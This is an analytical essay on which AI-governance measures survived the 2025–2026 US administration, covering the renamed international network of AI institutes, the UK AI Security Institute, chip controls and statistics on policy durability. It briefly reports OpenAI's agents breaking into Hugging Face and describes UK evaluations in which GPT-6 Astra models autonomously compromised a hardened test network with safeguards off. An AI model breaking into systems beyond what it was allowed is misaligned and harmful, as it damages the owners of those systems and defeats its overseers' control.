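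The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", but does not explain why those priorities required dropping "safety". AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke mostly about trust, which the government considers vital for people to adopt AI.

The most likely reason for the change is that the old name no longer suited two of the network's most important members. Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States had done the same in June. An American official could more easily defend belonging to a network for measurement than to one for AI safety. The new name also describes the network's earlier work reasonably well, since all three joint exercises were mainly about testing methods.

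| Meeting | What the network announced or discussed | American role |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Mission statement, first joint test | Host and chair |
| Paris, February 2025 | Second joint test | Not named as a participant in the test |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content | Attended, but not named as a participant in the test |
| San Diego, December 2025 | New name, good practice in automated testing | Host |
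| Seoul, July 2026 | First full guide to good practice | Listed as a member; attendance by country not published |

### What the network did in 2026

In 2026 the network has mostly produced guidance. In February it published eight points agreed in San Diego. Under these, testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the participants could not settle how much to disclose when the details of a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute later proposed publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons.

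The longer guide, published in July, is for outside evaluators, such as companies that test AI for businesses. It explains how to choose an existing test, run it and find faults in it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much it helps someone do harm. Governments worried about catastrophes most need answers on those subjects. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, which seems overdue, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

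The United States remained involved at least into early 2026, but described the purpose in its own terms. CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST also noted that the points of agreement reflected much of CAISI's own work. The July guide supports this claim, since it builds on NIST's draft guidance and refers to it throughout. The United States has been absent from the later joint tests, but its methods are central to the network's current recommendations.

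*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) still lists the American office as one of the network's ten members. The three accompanying articles came from Singapore, Canada and France. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their names, although the American and British institutes dropped it.

### The British institute

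Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, the same month the American institute was announced, and was the first of the two to change its name. Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

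Some of the institute's work changed along with its name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. The government also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", in a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. That resembles the narrowing of CAISI's mission four months later.

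The British government kept the old safety agenda's concern with loss of control and placed it under the heading of security, whereas CAISI's mission does not mention loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one. It is a research organisation inside a government department. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up its previous department and moved it to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the move as part of strengthening the centre of government, alongside a new AI task force. A plan reported three months later would bring senior officials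 from the American administration's own testing office into the White House, for similar reasons and with a similar risk to independence. The British move did not require an act of Parliament, and a later prime minister could move or shrink the institute just as easily.

The British institute stands out for its budget, roughly six to eight times the American office's, and for regularly publishing reports on named American models. On 1 December 2026 it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network. Unlike an earlier, easier test, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted weakness. The institute had built its harder test networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

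Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The median cost was $168.

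The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

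The tests were run with the models' safeguards switched off, which is also good evidence of access. The public can't use the models in that form, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The American office may well have run similar tests, but it seldom publishes them. An American bank that wants a government assessment of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a company network can therefore get a better one from the British government than from its own.

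### Whether the network needs American leadership

The network clearly does not depend on the United States for its organisation. Singapore and Britain led the later joint tests, Britain now coordinates the members, and the work continued when the United States took no visible part in it. The change of administration did make the network less ambitious. In 2024 the members set out to study safety and agree on how to assess risks, but by 2026 they were mostly writing advice on how to run tests properly, partly to help businesses adopt AI with confidence. Because the main activity has continued under a narrower aim, the network counts as kept with a changed purpose.

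The administration had little reason to leave the network. Membership is not binding and costs little, and it lets NIST shape how other countries test American products. If the United States left, Britain and the European Union would write the testing guidance without it. The UN panel offered no comparable benefit, which may be why the United States voted against the panel but hosted the network.

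Britain can coordinate the network without American help, but the foreign members still depend on the United States for access to the strongest models. American companies make these models and share them with foreign governments voluntarily, and Washington can interfere with that sharing. Taken literally, the June 2026 directive that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models covered the British institute's non-American staff and the testers of every other foreign member. Another such order could leave the foreign members with only older or open-weight models to test.

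## What distinguished the measures that lasted

Of the eleven measures graded so far, seven were still doing recognisable work in December 2026, including the network of institutes. The table lists each outcome with the three factors that might explain it.

| Measure | Outcome | Statutory basis | National-security framing | Industry acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China: framework | Kept | Authorising | Yes | Opposed |
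| Chip controls on China: default refusal of H200-class chips | Replaced | Authorising | Yes | Opposed |
| Seoul commitments | Kept | None | Partly | Accepted |
| International AI Safety Report | Kept | None | Partly | Accepted |
| California's SB 53 | Kept | Mandating | Partly | Divided |
| US AI Safety Institute and its successors | Kept with a changed purpose | None | Partly | Accepted |
| International network of institutes | Kept with a changed purpose | None | No | Little affected |
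| OMB's rules for agencies' own AI | Kept with a changed purpose | Mandating | No | Little affected |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Replaced | None | Partly | Accepted |
| AI diffusion rule | Replaced | Authorising | Yes | Opposed |
| Colorado's act of 2024 | Replaced | Mandating | No | Opposed |
| Duty to report large training runs | Dropped | Authorising | Yes | Unclear |

The marks describe each measure as it stood in January 2025, or at enactment for SB 53. The counts below use only the first of the two rows for chip controls. The table omits New York's RAISE Act because it has not taken effect.

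The chip-control framework and the diffusion rule match on all three factors, yet BIS kept the first and repealed the second. The Seoul commitments and the 2023 list also match on all three but had different outcomes. The three factors, even combined, therefore can't fully explain which measures lasted.

### How often such measures survive

Losing four measures out of eleven in under two years is a lot by the usual standards of American government.

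Executive orders mostly stay in force. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and later political conditions. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended her data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that presidents never revoked 74% of them. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

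Based on those figures, Executive Order 14110 had roughly a 15% chance of being revoked during Trump's term, but he revoked it within hours of taking office. The average is a poor guide here because so many of the orders were routine, such as those setting aside public land, and few successors would bother to cancel them.

The 2025 reversals were also unusually broad. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017. Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's actions on his first day in 2025, though that count includes memoranda as well as orders.

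Some statistical findings on executive orders are fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data, they found that a single 1986 Reagan order accounted for about 23% of all revocations, mostly of orders that no longer did anything. Several effects changed direction when they added or removed control variables. The most reliable predictor of revocation was disagreement between the old and new presidents, who disagreed widely in January 2025.

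Federal agencies end more often than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and counted 251 that had ended by the last year. That is 59%, though his text gives 62%. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, so the average risk was:

251 / 6,477 ≈ 3.9% a year

An agency created by statute had about half the yearly risk of termination of one created by executive action. A president from a different party than the agency's founder raised the risk by about 67%, and the risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress.

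Spending programmes last even longer. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites an estimate that a programme has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years.

None of these groups closely resembles a list that includes company pledges and a report run from London. The AI measures were also new and prominent, which made them likely targets. But the comparison is a useful warning about the survivors. Even at four times Lewis's average risk, an agency would have about a 71% chance of lasting two years:

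(1 − 4 × 0.039)² ≈ 0.71

The survival of the AI Safety Institute's successor to December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that anything in particular protected it.

### Statutory basis

The AI measures with no statute survived more often than those under one. Four of the five with no statute survived, compared with two of the three under a mandating statute and one of the three under an authorising statute. By contrast, Thrower wrote in an article about Trump's first orders that executive orders "are not as durable as laws or regulations", and Lewis's figures suggest a similar pattern for agencies.

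Governments tend to use the law when they expect resistance. They did not need a statute to make companies review a scientific report, for example. The measures with legal force were therefore the ones that somebody had a reason to fight, so their record does not show that a legal basis is harmful.

The chip controls show that a rule can be reversed even when the statute authorising it stays in force. Under the same 2018 Act, BIS wrote the diffusion rule and then stopped enforcing it, and barred the H20 and then approved it four months later. The Act preserved the power to restrict exports, so when officials wanted to limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in November 2026, they could act without waiting for Congress. The Defense Production Act likewise remains in force after the reporting duty ended, and a later president could use it to order new surveys.

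A statute that requires a measure protects it more, because Congress would have to act to end the requirement. OMB's memos are the clearest example, though the law requires OMB to issue a memo and leaves much of its content to the agency.

The president couldn't repeal Colorado's act either, but that did little to protect it because its own authors already had doubts. The state legislature delayed the act and then replaced it.

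### National-security framing

Neither the diffusion rule nor the reporting duty survived, though both came with detailed security arguments. Much the same reasoning continued to support the chip controls, which remained in place.

Whether a measure lasted may have depended on whom it restricted. The chip controls were aimed at China, whereas the diffusion rule also restricted countries such as Poland and India, and the reporting duty applied to American companies. A security argument may protect a measure only when its main target is an adversary. This explanation fits all three cases, but with so few cases it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. The chip controls also limited Nvidia's sales to China, so their burden arguably fell partly on an American company.

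Security framing is better at explaining which parts of the surviving measures officials and authors kept. CAISI's mission, the British institute's focus, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' promises to the White House all lost bias as a subject but retained hacking and weapons. OMB's memo is an exception because it still requires agencies to test systems that affect people's rights, a requirement it justifies without citing foreign threats.

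Timing also makes it hard to tell whether security language helped CAISI, the American institute, survive. It and its British counterpart both adopted more of that language in 2025, partway through the period in question. Officials may have decided to keep CAISI first and then looked for a way to justify it, so its later mission statement may be a result of that decision rather than the reason for it.

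### Industry acceptance

Nvidia lobbied hard against tighter chip controls, but the framework lasted. The company had more success in loosening the controls. BIS approved the H20 and then created a route for the H200, although the government's wish for a share of the revenue and its trade talks with China probably influenced those decisions too.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary company pledges, and they survived even though nobody enforced them. They lasted partly because each company could rewrite its own framework. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral promise to pause without leaving the agreement. A penalty for such changes would have made the commitments stronger, but fewer companies would probably have signed.

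*Persistent Unilateral Action* offers a theoretical reason to expect companies' attitudes to matter. In its formal model, the power of interest groups determines whether a president's policy lasts after the president leaves office, and the policy can also start a feedback loop that weakens the opposition. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 looks a little like that feedback loop. But it came after the Hugging Face break-in, so a year under the law may have had little to do with it.

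Industry acceptance fits the outcomes better than the other two factors. Three of the four measures accepted by industry survived, and the White House replaced the fourth with another pledge that several of the same companies signed. Of the three measures that industry opposed, only the chip-control framework survived.

All four measures that companies accepted also had no statute behind them. Companies' support may have protected these measures, or companies may have supported them because the measures had no legal force. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a binding law that industry welcomed from the start. SB 53 comes closest, but companies were divided over it.

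### Who could end each measure

The president and his appointees controlled five of the eleven measures: the chip controls, the diffusion rule, the reporting duty, the AI Safety Institute and, within the limits Congress had set, OMB's guidance. Three of those five survived (60%). The other six depended mainly on companies, states or foreign governments, and four of them survived (67%), so the two groups had nearly the same survival rate.

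Trump could not end some measures he disliked because they were outside his control. He could not repeal SB 53, and the International AI Safety Report was published even though the United States refused to back it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order*, which favours overriding state AI laws, regretted that Congress had passed up chances to do so.

However, this protection works only against the president, and whoever controls a measure can still end it. The companies and the White House shared control of the 2023 list, and together they moved on to a new agreement. How secure a measure is depends on what its controller wants, which can change without an election in Washington.

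### Low cost and weak demands

Most of the measures that survived, including the international network of AI safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the Seoul commitments, require little of anyone, so opponents have little reason to attack them.

The burden on companies doesn't by itself explain which measures lasted. The reporting duty placed little burden on the few companies it covered, by BIS's estimate, yet it ended on the first day of Trump's second term. The chip controls are expensive for Nvidia but have lasted since 2022.

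A measure that survived 2025 because it demanded too little to provoke opposition could still disappear in a later budget, because nobody may care enough to keep it. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that a policy with meagre benefits creates no group willing to defend it. Their example is Model Cities, a 1960s urban renewal programme. Its designers wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed the law, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total. No city received enough to care much about the programme, and the government folded it into another one a few years later.

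### Age and the start of operation

All the AI measures were young in January 2025. The oldest, the chip controls, were 27 months old, while Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that spending programmes become safer only after about ten years. Small differences in age don't explain the outcomes, since the 2023 commitments were four months older than the AI Safety Institute but fared worse.

Whether a measure was already in operation seems to have mattered more. The diffusion rule and Colorado's act fell before companies had to comply with them, and the permanent version of the reporting rule fell while it was still a proposal. By contrast, the institute already had staff and testing agreements, and BIS had been licensing chip exports for two years. The 2023 commitments are again an exception, because companies had been following them, with varying success, since signing them.

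Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) offers a reason for this, based on earlier changes to taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. He argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old political arrangements and created new interests in their place. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also abolished the agency that had protected the established carriers. New airlines then appeared and carriers invested in new route systems (Kelman, *How to sustain reforms*, 2008), so returning to the old rules would have hurt companies that had not existed before.

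Two other reforms went badly. Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986 but left its own procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and lobbyists gradually won new loopholes. In 1988 it expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The beneficiaries objected to paying immediately for benefits that would come later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Opponents also falsely claimed that everyone would owe the highest premium of $800, which only the richest would have paid. Congress repealed the law about a year after passing it.

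Opponents of Colorado's act and the diffusion rule could point to the costs before anyone had seen the benefits.

These comparisons apply only partly to AI. Patashnik studied large reforms in which whole industries or millions of citizens had money at stake, and AI measures have created few interests of that size. One small example is Scale, an AI company that has a partnership with the Commerce Department's testing office. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a benchmark that helps government agencies assess the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the company's first benchmark through the partnership. A company with such a partnership has some reason to want the office to continue, but far less than an airline has to defend the routes it depends on.

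Physical results can also make a policy hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents later revoked 21% of orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of orders that mainly set rules. The reporting duty left behind little more than companies' answers to a survey, so Trump had almost nothing to dismantle. For chip controls, physical results make loosening harder to reverse. BIS can withdraw an H200 licence at any time, but it can't recover the chips Nvidia has already delivered.

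### The alarms of 2026

The Mythos Preview announcement and the Hugging Face break-in help explain why the government resumed some of the work it had abandoned, though both came too late to affect which measures survived 2025. The government made new testing agreements, invited developers to share models before release and obtained new promises from companies.

Other things changed at the same time. The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* cites an account that Mythos "spooked the national security apparatus", but it also mentions new AI rules in other countries and David Sacks's removal as AI czar in March. Alarm was also not enough by itself. Trump called off the signing of his cybersecurity order in late May, more than a month after the Mythos announcement. One source quoted by Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explained that Trump "just hates regulation".

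The measures that returned were also weaker than those that had been removed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the June order ruled out a licensing agency for AI, like the one that approves medicines, but built much of the structure that compulsory oversight would need. Just Security (2026) instead describes the order as coordinated self-regulation, consistent with the administration's habit of forming alliances with powerful companies. Coordinated self-regulation is the better description so far, because developers can still decline to take part.

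The measures of 2026 may prove fragile because they began in a crisis, and Patashnik and Zelizer point out that opponents can later say the emergency has passed. They mention the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young people from 1933 and lost its purpose when the Second World War drew them into the army and the factories. Dangerous AI models are unlikely to disappear as that unemployment did. But a year without a serious incident would make the White House accord easier to neglect, and no statute would prevent this.

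### How much eleven cases can show

A few of the grades could reasonably be different, and with so few cases, changing them would change the results. OMB rescinded its old memo in full, so the memo could count as replaced. Only one of three measures under a mandating statute would then have survived, and the case for statutes would look much weaker. The 2023 list could count as kept, since several signatories still do much of what they promised. In that case, all four measures that industry accepted would have survived.

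The cases aren't independent either. BIS wrote three of the measures, and the fate of the international network is tied to that of the American office that founded it. An administration that keeps one has a reason to keep a related one, so two related cases are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

The choice of cases may also make AI measures look more durable than they were. Lewis criticised a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman for this bias. Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that very few had ended, but his method missed every agency created and closed between those years. A list of well-known AI measures can similarly miss small programmes that ended quickly, because people forget them. The list includes SB 53 because it passed but omits SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

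In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower notes that her 2017 article concentrated on constraints from outside the executive branch. This gap in the research also matters here, because disputes within the branch, between the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the president's advisers, did much to determine what happened to the testing office and the chip rules.

The record covers less than 23 months under one president, from 20 January 2025 to early December 2026, compared with the 52 years and ten presidents that Lewis studied.

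### The AI Safety Institute under each explanation

The institute is a good case for comparing the explanations, because they disagree about it. This is what each would have predicted in January 2025:

| Explanation | The institute's position in January 2025 | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | No statute of its own | Dropped |
| National-security framing | Tests for weapons and hacking, within a wider safety mission | Kept with a changed purpose |
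| Industry acceptance | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| Control outside the presidency | None, since Commerce could close it | No protection, so probably dropped |
| Low cost and weak demands | A budget of about $10 million and no power over companies | Kept |
| Age and start of operation | 14 months old and already testing models | Kept |
| Alarming events | None yet | Neglected until an alarm, then revived |

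The statutory explanation did worst. Lewis's estimates show how strong a warning it would have given. The institute lacked a statute, had a president from the other party and faced a government under one party's control. Multiplying the three effects in his first model gives:

2.08 × 1.68 × 1.95 ≈ 6.8

The institute's yearly risk of ending would therefore have been nearly seven times that of an agency with a statute, a friendly president and a divided government. That risk is high, but it does not mean closure was certain. Lewis's data also fit the institute badly, because he left out research bodies and offices too small for the government's official manual, and he would not have counted a change of name as an ending.

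Security framing predicts this outcome exactly, but it would also have predicted the same outcome for the reporting duty, which ended on the new administration's first day. Acceptance, low cost and an early start all predict survival, so this case can't show which of them mattered. None of them predicts the change of purpose.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, suggest why the administration might have changed the institute instead of closing it. Politicians have reason to hesitate before closing an agency, because closure is hard to reverse and a replacement is expensive to build. Lutnick avoided both problems by giving the institute a new name and mission. When Mythos appeared a year later, the government still had experienced testers, although it made surprisingly little use of them.

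The quality of the institute's work may have mattered less to its survival than its supporters would like. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that how well an agency met its targets did not predict whether ministers closed it. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that a previous minister had created, as a way of making their mark. The same motive might help explain why the American institute has had three names in three years.

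Alarm could explain the timing of the 2026 expansion, since the new testing agreements came about a month after Mythos. It does not explain why the White House removed the office's new director four days into the job, in the same month that Mythos made testing urgent.
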